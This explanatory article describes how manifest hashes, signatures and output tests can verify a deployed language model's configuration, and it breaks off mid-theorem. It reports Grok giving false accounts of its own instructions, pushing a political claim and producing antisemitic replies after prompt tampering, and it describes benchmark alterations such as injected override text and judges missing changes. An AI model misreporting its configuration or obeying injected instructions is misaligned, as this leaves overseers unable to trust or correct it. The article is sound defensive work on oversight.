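# Manifest hashes and telemetry hooks for checking deployed language models

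## The parts of a deployed language model and who controls them

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. When a company deploys one in a chat product, it adds other software and written instructions, and a change to any of these parts can change the replies. Manifest hashes and telemetry hooks are two tools for checking such a system while it is in use. A manifest is a structured list of the system's parts. Its hash is a short fingerprint, computed from the list, that changes if anyone alters a listed part. A telemetry hook is code at a fixed point in the running system that emits a record whenever execution reaches that point. Both are general engineering terms and don't belong to a particular standard.

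The serving stack is everything between a request and its reply. The easiest way to learn its parts is to follow one request through it.

### From a question to a reply

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop has a support assistant named Robin, and a customer types, "Can I return a kettle I bought five weeks ago?"

The question first reaches a router, which picks the model and the machine that will handle it. A router may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model, or turn to a second model when the first is busy or refuses, but the customer sees only the reply. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, promises in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". (A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results.) The promise suggests that such switching does happen,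 and the benchmark charts in the same card label a competitor's scores "with fallback".

Software then assembles the text that the model will receive. The system prompt goes first and contains instructions that the customer normally never sees. Much of it is persona configuration, the instructions and settings that give an assistant its name, role, tone and limits, such as "You are Robin," "Be brief," "Discuss only our products" and "Never promise a refund." Some companies keep these lines in a separate character file, and some add a small set of extra weights to keep the style consistent. The shop may not write all of the instructions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a safety prompt that xAI places before every conversation, followed by the customer company's own system message.

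For the kettle, Robin also needs the returns policy, so a retrieval step searches the shop's documents and adds the matching passages to Robin's input. If the index still holds last year's policy, Robin will quote it. Retrieval from the open web can go wrong in odder ways. In July 2025, according to an xAI statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), users asked Grok for its surname. It didn't have one, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder (2025) reported that when Grok 4 was asked for its opinion on a contested topic, it searched for Elon Musk's posts on the subject. In these cases, text written by strangers and by the company's owner became part of the model's input when a user asked a question.

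A chat template is a short formatting program that joins the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's words, with markers between them in the pattern used in the model's training. With the wrong template, the model may treat the shop's rules as part of the customer's message. A tokenizer then splits the formatted text into numbered fragments called tokens.

The model then uses its weights, the numbers fixed by training and often many billions of them, to compute a score for every token that could come next. Sampling settings control how the software chooses among those tokens. The best known is the temperature, T. If token i has score zᵢ, the software picks it with probability exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. If "yes" scores one point more than "no" in the kettle example, the odds in favour of "yes" are about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1 and about 7.4 to 1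 at T = 0.5. Another common setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored 60.0% on a test of circuit and chip design at its "xhigh" effort setting and 53.0% at "high".

While writing a reply, the model may request a tool, such as a lookup of the customer's order. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. Finally, an output filter can block or replace the draft reply; many systems also filter the incoming question. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports hacking ability and refusal behaviour separately, because what it calls the deployed configuration refuses most clearly harmful requests. Testing the weights without the safeguards would therefore give a poor idea of how the system responds to customers.

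Another easily missed component is the settings that a server sends to software already installed elsewhere. In July 2026, a security researcher using the name Cereblab found that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was copying users' whole code repositories to xAI's cloud storage. In one trial, the request to the model was about 192 kilobytes and the upload was 5.1 gigabytes. Hours after he published, xAI's server began sending a flag that turned off the uploads, according to the Russian-language news report *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026). The installed program's version did not change, so a hash of the program file would have matched before and after.

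Small changes to a deployed model's configuration can affect how often it lies. In its model card for Grok 4 Fast, xAI reports results on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model sticks to its beliefs under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate was 0.47 with reasoning on and 0.63 with it off. Adding three short sentences to the system prompt telling the model to be truthful lowered those rates to 0.21 and 0.54. Outsiders also have reason to want the configuration itself rather than a description of it, because xAI writes in one passage of the card that it has implemented an honesty instruction as a mitigation, and in another that the deployed system prompt contains no such instruction.

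The effect of a system prompt can depend on the model's weights. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an automated audit of how often models cooperated with misuse in tasks that involve taking actions. When the system prompt was overridden, Grok 4.20's rate rose from 0.18 to 0.32, while the older Grok 4's stayed at 0.16. xAI attributes this to the newer model following system prompts more closely. So a company that keeps its old prompt but swaps in new weights has, in practice, a new and untested assistant.

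### Who sets each part

The developer trains the model, the host runs it on its machines, and the deployer builds a product on it, as the shop does with Robin. One company can be all three, as xAI is when someone talks to Grok on xAI's website. The user types the question and reads the answer. An auditor checks the system on somebody's behalf, often with less access than any of the companies involved. Sometimes the auditor gets a slightly different version of the system. For example, xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, not the version it released.

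Who controls each part depends on the business arrangement. When a developer publishes its weights, the user or the hosting service can decide the system prompt, as the July edition of Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) points out for DeepSeek and Meta. Other companies may also handle a request on its way to the model. xAI, for example, sells access to Grok 4.6 both directly and through gateways such as OpenRouter, Cloudflare and Databricks. The table shows who usually controls each part under two arrangements the shop could choose. An API is an interface through which one company's software calls another's.

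| Component | The shop calls the developer's API | The shop rents published weights from a host |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Developer, plus any gateway | Host |
| Weights and tokenizer | Developer | Developer makes them; host picks the copy to load |
| Safety text ahead of the system prompt | Developer | Host, if it adds any |
| System prompt and persona configuration | Shop | Shop |
| Chat template | Developer | Host, usually starting from the developer's file |
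| Retrieved documents and tools | Mostly the shop | Mostly the shop |
| Sampling settings | Shop, within the developer's limits | Shop, within the host's limits |
| Filters | Developer and shop | Host and shop |
| Serving software and hardware | Developer or its cloud supplier | Host |

In neither column does the shop control everything that shapes Robin's answer about the kettle, and the customer controls nothing but the question.

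### Hashes, signatures and log records

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Every SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long, whether the input is one word or hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest; a brute-force search would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same file by comparing their 64-character digests, without showing each other the file.

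The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Signing software computes a digital signature from the private key and the document's digest, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this document, but not that what the document says is true.

A log record is an entry that software writes when something happens, typically with the time, the event and a few details, such as "14:02:07, order lookup, order 5512, found". Whoever runs the software can ordinarily edit or delete these entries, so an ordinary log is a self-report, meaning a hash, version name or log that comes from the party whose conduct is in question.

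### The Grok incident of May 2025

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about other things, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service or a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced the behaviour and asked the chatbot whether it had instructions to promote the claim. Grok answered no, which shows that a model's own account of its configuration is unreliable.

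xAI's explanation was that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every alteration. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. It did not explain how an unauthorised person came to have such access or why the change at first went unnoticed, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* observed.

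On xAI's account, then, the fault lay in a few lines of text, and for some hours the configuration in service was not the one the company had approved. The same thing had happened three months before. An employee had added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and had done so "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin put it to users on X. Fortune (2025) reported that X users found the line themselves, because xAI left Grok's prompt open for them to read. (Some later accounts misdate this earlier episode to February 2024.)

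### Whether the published prompts are the ones in use

Within two months, xAI had failed to keep its promise to publish the prompts. On the night of 7 July 2025, it changed code upstream of the X bot, which brought deprecated instructions back into use. The bot produced antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies for 16 hours, until xAI switched it off. To find the lines responsible, xAI's engineers had to remove pieces of the instructions and watch the effect. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints those lines, one of which told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find that text. He urged xAI to update the public copy automatically with each deployment, because the manual process was "clearly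 not adequate for the job".

xAI did publish fixes that month, and it repeated in the Grok 4 Fast card of September 2025 that it publishes the prompts of its consumer products. But the record after that is thin. The GitHub page of xAI, as it stood in late October, gave 2 September as the date of the last update to the prompts, which was before the Grok 4 Fast card came out. In November the Future of Life Institute (2025) still credited the company with releasing its prompts regularly. When the repository was about a year old, its last change lay six months back, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an undated page on a site that tracks code repositories. Meanwhile xAI had put Grok 4.20 into its consumer apps. That model has a mode in which several subagents work together, each with its own instructions, and its card has no section on published prompts at all. It is possible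 that xAI wrote all this without touching any prompt in the public repository. It is much likelier that the repository had fallen behind. Willison evidently thought so by April 2026, when he described Anthropic as the only major laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its user-facing chat systems.

xAI has since released more prompts, though for a different product. In July 2026 it published the source code of Grok Build with the prompts included, but Willison (2026) noted that the code arrived as a single commit (one recorded change), so readers cannot see how the prompts had developed.

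Even if xAI had kept the repository fully up to date, an outsider could not have told whether the text on GitHub was the text in use, because nothing connects the public file to the running bot. Asking the bot for its prompt gives unclear results. When a user tried this on Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, it replied that it could not show the prompt and agreed that it had instructions to keep it hidden. Willison at first took this for deliberate secrecy. He then added that the website might be failing to display parts of the prompt, and later that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4. He concluded that there was no way to be sure.

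Better disclosure narrows this gap but does not close it. Anthropic has posted the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, with a log of changes. But the posted versions leave out the descriptions of the model's tools, and they do not apply to the API, which a shop like Robin's would probably use. Outsiders have even less to compare against at some other companies. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, six companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on basic information about the model itself.

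Anyone who relies on such a system needs to know whether its configuration is the one somebody approved, and what the system is doing. Manifest hashes address the first question and telemetry hooks address the second. In May 2025, a comparison with the approved prompt could have exposed the change at once, provided that the person who made it could not also replace the hash. But a hash check may not be enough. In the July failure, xAI's prompt file could have matched its approved hash while code further upstream fed the bot instructions that the company thought it had retired.

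## How a configuration is listed, hashed and signed

Checking a deployed model means comparing two manifests. The declared manifest describes the configuration that somebody approved or tested, and the observed manifest describes the system running now. If both are accurate and match, no listed component has changed since the approval or test.

A manifest M lists n components as pairs (aᵢ, dᵢ), where aᵢ is the name of component cᵢ and dᵢ is its digest. To compute each digest, a program converts the component to bytes in one agreed way, called its canonical form, and applies a hash function H, so dᵢ = H(canon(cᵢ)). The program then hashes the canonical form of M to get the root hash R = H(canon(M)).

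### A manifest for Robin

Suppose the appliance shop rents published weights from a host, so the files are available to hash. If it called a developer's API instead, it could list only the model's name in the manifest. A manifest for Robin might look like this, with a label in place of each real digest.

| Component | What the program hashes | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight file, in blocks | WEIGHTS-1 |
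| Tokenizer | The tokenizer files | TOKENIZER-1 |
| Chat template | The template file | TEMPLATE-1 |
| System prompt | The exact text, including "Never promise a refund" | PROMPT-1 |
| Tools | The name, description and inputs of the order lookup | TOOLS-1 |
| Retrieval | The returns policy and other shop documents | DOCUMENTS-1 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, maximum length | SETTINGS-1 |
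| Filters and routing | The rules and any filter model | RULES-1 |
| Serving software | The installed program files | SOFTWARE-1 |
| **Root** | The nine rows above, in canonical form | ROOT-1 |

Whoever draws up the list decides which changes affect the root, because changing an unlisted component leaves the root the same. They also decide how finely to divide the list. The shop edits its documents every week, so it lists them in a separate row. Otherwise every new delivery charge would look like a change to Robin's instructions.

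### Canonical form

Hash functions work on bytes and take no account of meaning. Here are two ways to write the same settings in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
{"name": "Robin", "temperature": 0.20}
{"temperature":0.2,"name":"Robin"}
```

Software reads both lines as the same settings, but the key order, the spaces and the extra zero give them unrelated digests. If the shop hashed the file as it stood, saving it in a different editor could set off an alarm.

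*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form for JSON that removes these differences. It drops the white space between elements, sorts the keys, including those in nested objects, and gives every number one fixed spelling. Both lines above become {"name":"Robin","temperature":0.2}. Items in a list keep their order because it may matter, as in a list of backup models to try in turn. RFC 8785 is an informational document and not an internet standard, so two companies that want comparable hashes have to agree to use it.

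The scheme treats each number as a double-precision value, which can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion. If two random seeds above that limit differ only in the last digit, they can have the same canonical form and therefore the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

Settings left out of the file also matter, because the host's software fills them in with defaults. If Robin's file omits the temperature, an update to that software could change the default without changing the file. Bernstein's *Named team manifests*, the documentation of an open-source tool for running teams of AI agents, describes writing out all the defaults in a canonical form before hashing.

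The system prompt is a different case, because the model reads its exact characters. Pipe-Works' *Interpretive Provenance Chain (IPC) and Hashing System* documents a project in which a small language model writes character descriptions. The project's software strips the spaces at the start and end of each prompt line before hashing, on the grounds that indentation is just residue from text editors. But indentation can matter in a code sample or a nested list, and the model still receives the unstripped text, so two different inputs could share a hash. Hashing the prompt byte for byte is safer for checking a deployment, even if a stray space occasionally causes a false alarm.

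### One changed word, and very large files

Suppose someone edits Robin's prompt so that "Never promise a refund" reads "Always promise a refund". The digest in the system prompt row changes from PROMPT-1 to PROMPT-2. Because that row is part of the manifest, the root changes from ROOT-1 to ROOT-2. The other eight digests stay the same.

Separate digests show which component changed, while a single hash over everything would show only that something had changed. In July 2025, separate digests could have narrowed xAI's search for the lines behind Grok's antisemitic posts, provided that the list covered the upstream code. They also save work, because a company with five assistants on the same model can hash the weights once and reuse the result.

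The manifest's root ties together one particular set of components, which signing each file separately would not do. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that people can mix separately signed files that were never meant to go together. For example, Robin's old prompt and new tool descriptions might each carry a valid signature although nobody had tested the combination.

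Pipe-Works joins a hash of the input, a hash of the prompt, the model's name and three settings into one string, with colons between them, and hashes the string. Without a separator, "ab" followed by "cd" would give the same string as "abc" followed by "d", so two different configurations could have the same hash.

Weight files can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and hashing them from start to finish is slow. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) one hash for a small model, a hash per file for a larger one, and hashes of portions of files for the largest. Splitting the hashing this way lets several processors share the work.

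A list of block hashes can get long, and a Merkle tree reduces it to one value. For a file with four blocks, B₁ to B₄, the program hashes each block to get h₁ to h₄. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, giving h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), where ‖ means "followed by". The root of the tree is H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄). To check B₃ against the root, a verifier needs only B₃, h₄ and h₁₂.

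The saving grows with the file. A 100-gigabyte file in one-megabyte blocks has 100,000 blocks, but the proof for any one of them takes only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. An auditor could pick blocks at random and check them without copying the whole file. If 1% of the blocks differed from the approved ones, 300 random checks would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Further training usually alters most of a model's weights, so spot checks would catch it quickly. They would almost certainly miss an edit to a single block, which only a full check can rule out.

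### Who approved it, and when

ROOT-1 identifies a configuration but doesn't show whether anyone approved it. So the shop writes a short approval record containing the root, Robin's name, the date, the approver and a reference to the test results. The approver signs the record with a private key, and the shop stores it with the manifest. The manifest omits the date because otherwise the same configuration would get a new root each time somebody re-approved it. It must also omit the signature, since nobody can sign bytes that already include that signature. Bernstein leaves signatures and the signers' public keys out of its canonical form for this reason.

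The people who edit the prompts should not have access to the approver's key. If the person who altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 could also have signed a new approval, the altered prompt would have passed a signature check.

Checking reverses the order of signing. The verifier first decides whose signatures to trust, then checks the signature, and finally recomputes the hash of every component and compares it with the signed list. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between training and publication, and to check it as late as possible, ideally just before the software loads the files into memory. This check does not cover what happens after loading, though protected hardware can take the measurement closer to the running model.

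If a signing key leaks, a thief can use it to approve anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this danger by issuing short-lived certificates tied to an existing identity, such as a GitHub account. It also records each signing in a public log whose entries can't be changed or removed. The log helps only if somebody reads it, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the page for its model-signing package, tells signers to watch for uses of their identity that they didn't make.

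### Hashes and other ways to identify a model

The owner of a version name can move it to new content. Pipe-Works promises that two runs with the same combined identifier "used identical inputs in every respect", but it identifies the model by a name, such as "gemma2:2b", and not by a digest of the weights. If the publisher attached that name to new files, the identifier would stay the same even though the inputs had changed. Bernstein offers a compromise in which a reference consists of a readable name, an @ sign and the manifest's digest, so that people can read the name and software can check the digest.

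A hash identifies a configuration, and a signature identifies who vouched for it. Neither shows whether the configuration is good. If the head of customer service signs ROOT-2, Robin's manifest is valid even though it contains "Always promise a refund".

A model card can be wrong. The Grok 4 Fast card, for example, has passages that contradict each other. Including the digests of both the card and the weights in a signed manifest would stop anyone from swapping the card unnoticed, but it would not correct errors in the card.

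A software bill of materials (SBOM) is the closest thing to a manifest. It lists the components of a piece of software, and for an AI model it can include training datasets and the earlier model the developer started from. An SBOM may identify a component by name and version alone, so it doesn't necessarily show whether the bytes are the same. It may also omit what defines Robin, such as the system prompt and temperature.

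### Publishing the hash of a secret prompt

Many companies keep their system prompts secret, but they could still publish the hashes, which would commit them to a text without revealing it. If a regulator asks for the prompt a year later, the company hands it over and the regulator checks that its hash matches the published one. The company can't substitute a more flattering prompt, because it would have to find a second text with the same hash.

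A plain hash hides short texts poorly, because outsiders can hash guesses until one matches, and a single modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second. If they know that one entry is a temperature between 0 and 2 with one decimal place, they have only 21 values to try. A prompt is harder to guess, but they may know most of it from a leak or an earlier version and have to guess only the missing line.

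The standard remedy is to draw a long random value r, say 256 bits, and publish H(r ‖ prompt). Anyone testing a guess at the prompt must then also guess r, which is infeasible. The company reveals r only to the auditor, together with the prompt. Each component needs its own random value, because otherwise an auditor who received r for the prompt could use it to test guesses at the other components.

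If the company keeps the same r until the prompt changes, outsiders can see the date of each change without seeing the text. If it draws a new r every day, the published value changes daily, so outsiders can't tell when the prompt changed.

Listing, hashing and signing a prompt does not show that it is good. In February 2025, xAI could have published a valid hash of the Grok prompt that contained the unapproved line about Musk and Trump. A published hash becomes useful when someone independent has read the text behind it and is willing to endorse that version by name.

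### Signing formats in use

Most of the practical work so far concerns the files that model developers publish. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched version 1.0 of a program that signs models of any size or format. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the program's signature format as a specification that other software can follow.

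An OMS signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't require repackaging the model. The signature file has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, which lists file paths and digests. It is written in in-toto, a general format for claims about software in which each statement identifies its subjects by digest and makes a claim about them. The second layer is an envelope that holds the statement and the signature over it. The outermost layer adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate and, for signatures made through Sigstore, the entry in the public log. In a Red Hat demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a small, signed IBM model makes verification fail, even though the weights are unchanged.

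Model signing is in use, but not widely. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle among the sites with built-in signing, though it describes only a prototype that signs models as people upload them. The October 2025 release of the signing package was still labelled "alpha". A signature on the developer's files doesn't cover Robin's system prompt, so the shop would have to sign a folder containing its own prompt, settings and tool descriptions.

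By signing a list of hashes, the signer makes what the Coalition calls an integrity claim, which states that a model has a particular digest. A provenance claim also describes the process and inputs that produced the model. SLSA, a framework for securing the steps that produce software, has a format for provenance claims. For Robin's prompt, a provenance record could name the file's source, the change that produced this version and the colleague who reviewed it. The altered Grok prompt of May 2025 could not have had a truthful record of a review. The third kind of claim is about a property of the model, such as a test score.

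All of these fit into in-toto statements, but how to connect them is an open question. ralphbean, a GitHub user, asks whether the OMS signature should include hashes of the other records. If it did, nobody could remove an unfavorable test result without invalidating the signature, but the developer would have to sign the model again whenever a new test result arrived.

### Pinned prompts in agent tools

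Some tools for building AI agents come closer to the persona manifest in the table. Bernstein's manifests list the roles in a team of agents, a policy for choosing each role's model, and the SHA-256 digests of the template folders that define the roles. A command called "drift" hashes the folders again and compares the results with the manifest. If a template has changed without explanation, the command returns an error code, which an automated release process can use to stop the release. The command allows a template that the tool compressed on purpose, if the compression was recorded. Because the digests cover the templates, the manifest pins a team's instructions more firmly than the model that carries them out.

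Other tools list many settings but hash few of them. harn_modules' *personas.rs*, a source file from a library for running agents, defines a persona manifest with fields for tools, fallback models, reasoning effort, spending limits, an owner, tests, the percentage of users who will get the new version, and the persona's freedom to act, graded from "shadow" to "act_auto". It has no field for a digest, and the closest is an optional field for the revision of the source package. Users can't add a digest field themselves, because the software treats unknown fields as errors. The manifest is a good record of what a persona is supposed to be, but someone could rewrite a document that the manifest refers to by name without changing the manifest.

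### Signed tool requests

A manifest can also describe a single action. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way for language model applications to call outside tools. It does not require a signature on a request before the tool runs. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, add that step by giving every request a manifest of the form

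M = (M_u, M_m, τ)

M_u holds the part the user may see, such as a request number and the task. M_m holds the model, the tool, the permitted scope and the applicable policy. If Robin wanted to look up order 5512, M_m would name the lookup tool and permit it to read the order but not to edit it. The timestamp is τ.

The software writes the manifest M in canonical form, computes h = H(M) and checks that the fields are complete, the policy allows the tool and the timestamp is recent. If M passes every check, a protected signing module uses its private key sk to compute the signature σ = Sign_sk(h). A verifier checks σ before the tool runs and adds the accepted manifest to a log with a Merkle tree, so an auditor can later use about log₂ N hashes to confirm that a request is among the log's N entries.

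Jamshidi and colleagues tested this on batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic manifests, some of them deliberately faulty. In four settings, including healthcare and finance, the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of the faulty requests and took less than 5 milliseconds on average to verify a request. They also switched off one protection at a time. Without signatures, the share of faulty manifests accepted rose from 0.8% to 18.7%. Without the timestamp check, detection of replayed requests fell from 99.1% to 22.8%.

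Those figures are weaker evidence for the design than they seem. Changing a tool's name changes the hash, so a working signature check should catch practically every case. Yet in the document-retrieval setting, the check failed to reject 0.6% of requests with altered tool names or metadata. That looks like a defect in the software or the test data, since a flaw in the cryptography is far less likely. Verification also succeeded only about 80% of the time, regardless of batch size. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to delays in notifying systems that a signing key was no longer valid. If one in five of Robin's order lookups failed, the shop would soon turn the checks off.

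Other researchers would struggle to repeat the experiment, because the paper's table of settings has the placeholder "Specify actual value" in place of the temperature and does not make clear which hash function the system used. The design also assumes there are no malicious insiders, so it does not defend against a change like the one to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

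## What a matching hash establishes about behaviour

Suppose the shop tests Robin in 500 conversations, finds that it never promises a refund, and signs the manifest with root ROOT-1. Six weeks later the running system still has that root, and the shop would like to conclude that Robin still doesn't promise refunds. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Someone evaluated configuration C and found that it had property P.
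2. The running system's observed manifest matches the declared manifest of C.
3. The manifest covers everything that affects P.
4. The evaluation represents the way people actually use the system.

If all four premises are true, the running system has P. Comparing hashes supports only the premise that the manifests match, and only if the observed manifest is truthful. Evidence for the other premises has to come from testing and knowledge of how the system works.

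Stating P as a rate helps, because a model that samples its words at random may behave well in one conversation and badly in the next. If 500 conversations contain no refund promises, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If Robin has 10,000 conversations a month, that could mean 60 promises, even with every component as approved.

### Which system a test result describes

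A test result is of little use to people who can't tell which system it describes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split a claim such as "Robin never promises refunds" into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that somebody tested a configuration and found that it had this property. The referential assertion is that people who use Robin today reach the same configuration.

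The referential part of a claim consists of an identifier i, such as a model name, and a mapping r. The mapping gives the configuration r(i; c) that the identifier refers to on occasion c, which can include the date, the country and the type of account. A claim is bound if its identifier refers to the same configuration on every occasion for which people mean to rely on the claim, and unbound otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that the tester saw, but nobody can later work out from the identifier which system that was.

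The main example is an audit. A developer gives an auditor early access to a model, and the auditor certifies that it meets a content-safety standard. The developer then releases the model and keeps updating its prompts, filters and serving software under the same name. A year later, a regulator asks whether the certificate still applies. The regulator cannot tell from the name, so the certificate has become unbound although nobody has declared a change. The regulator has two expensive options: order new audits on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every conversation as possibly involving an uncertified system.

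A similar problem arose with Grok in late December 2025, when reports emerged that it could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. Claims about a model can stop applying to the deployed version without anyone intending to deceive. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier could not tell whether their results still held.

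A manifest's root ties a claim to a specific system better than a name does. If the auditor's certificate quotes ROOT-1, a later reader can check whether the running system has the same root. Configuration labels supplied by the provider are a poor substitute, since Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's labels kept changing even under dated model names. A root can't recreate the files it identifies, so somebody also has to keep copies of the components. Otherwise, a later auditor who doubts the result will have nothing to test.

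But if the 500 test conversations never touched on refunds, the shop has tied a worthless result very securely to ROOT-1.

### Changing one component at a time

If tests of a system's outputs reliably exposed changes to its configuration, there would be little need for hashes. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, built a benchmark called DIB-Bench to find out whether they do. (The initials stand for deployment-integrity blindness, their term for passing the outputs of a system whose components have changed.)

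The experiment started with an unaltered deployment and a manifest of SHA-256 hashes. Six altered versions each had one change to a listed component: a different model, an unauthorised instruction in the system prompt, a tool description that made a restricted tool look safe, override text in the retrieval material, a change to the record of supporting software, or a program that modified the model's replies after it had written them. Every version received 120 synthetic tasks, which included factual questions, decisions about whether a policy allowed a request, choices between tools, and attempts to extract a secret. Running all seven versions with three pairs of original and substitute models and three random seeds produced 7 × 120 × 3 × 3 = 7,560 scored examples.

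A rule-based program and two language models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, scored the outputs. The table gives the percentage of outputs each one accepted and the percentage of cases in which the hashes matched.

| Version | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano | Hashes match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Different model | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 | 0 |
| System prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0 |
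| Tools | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 | 0 |
| Supporting software | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Modified replies | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 | 0 |
| **Mean of the six altered versions** | **88.6** | **89.3** | **94.1** | **0** |

The hashes detected every change and identified the altered component each time. This was guaranteed, because the researchers altered only components listed in the manifest. The acceptance rates are more informative, since an operator who checked only outputs would have accepted most of the altered systems. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B even raised acceptance under the fixed rules from 92.8% to 100%.

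Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering, since average acceptance of altered outputs rose from 88.6% for fixed rules to 89.3% for Qwen3-8B and 94.1% for GPT-5-nano. This conclusion is weakened by the fact that both models also accepted more unaltered outputs than the rules did. The rules rejected 2.4% of unaltered outputs and 11.4% of altered ones, a ratio of about 5. GPT-5-nano rejected 0.3% and 5.9%, a ratio of about 20, so it rejected fewer outputs but each rejection was better evidence of a change. Another reasonable measure, the gap between the acceptance rates for unaltered and altered outputs, shows no steady trend, at 9.0 percentage points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. Three evaluators are also very few for a claim about evaluator strength, and GPT-5-nano ran with minimal reasoning effort.

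A judge that accepts a correct answer from an altered system has done its job. But asking the judge to look for tampering did not help. When Su and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from a system deviating from its declared policy, it flagged 54.0% of the unaltered outputs and 52.6% of those produced with the altered prompt.

Tests exposed changes when they covered the behaviour that had changed. Acceptance of the modified replies fell to 0% on tasks about keeping secrets, and acceptance of the altered tool description fell to 64% on tasks about choosing a tool. Acceptance stayed near 100% on most other kinds of task. Tests also revealed large drops in ability. On 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, replacing the model with a much smaller one reduced the number of completed tasks from seven to four.

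The experiment shows that output tests can miss a changed configuration, but not how often they would miss one in a commercial product. The main study used synthetic tasks, and the tested models had 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Each altered version had one change, whereas a real software release may have dozens. The experiment also assumed that the observed manifest was truthful, so it did not cover a host who alters a component and reports the old hash.

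### How many outputs a tester needs

Su and colleagues also prove limits on what any test of outputs can achieve. For a given question, the total variation distance between the approved deployment, A, and the altered one, B, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of replies. It is 0 if A and B give every reply with the same probability, and 1 if they have no possible replies in common. The quantity ε is the average of this distance over questions drawn from the test distribution. If both systems always give a fixed reply to each question, ε is the share of questions on which their replies differ.

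A tester asks N independently drawn questions and guesses whether the system is A or B. The tester's advantage is the probability of saying "altered" when the system is B, minus the probability of saying so when it is A. The first part of the theorem limits it:

advantage ≤ Nε

Each question and reply adds at most ε to the distance between the two systems' complete sets of results, so after N questions the distance is at most Nε. No method of analysing the results can make the detection rate exceed the false-alarm rate by more than that distance. Suppose an altered Robin differs from the approved one on one question in a thousand, and the shop asks 120 questions. Then Nε = 0.12. If the shop's test wrongly flags an unaltered system 5% of the time, it can detect the altered one at most 17% of the time.

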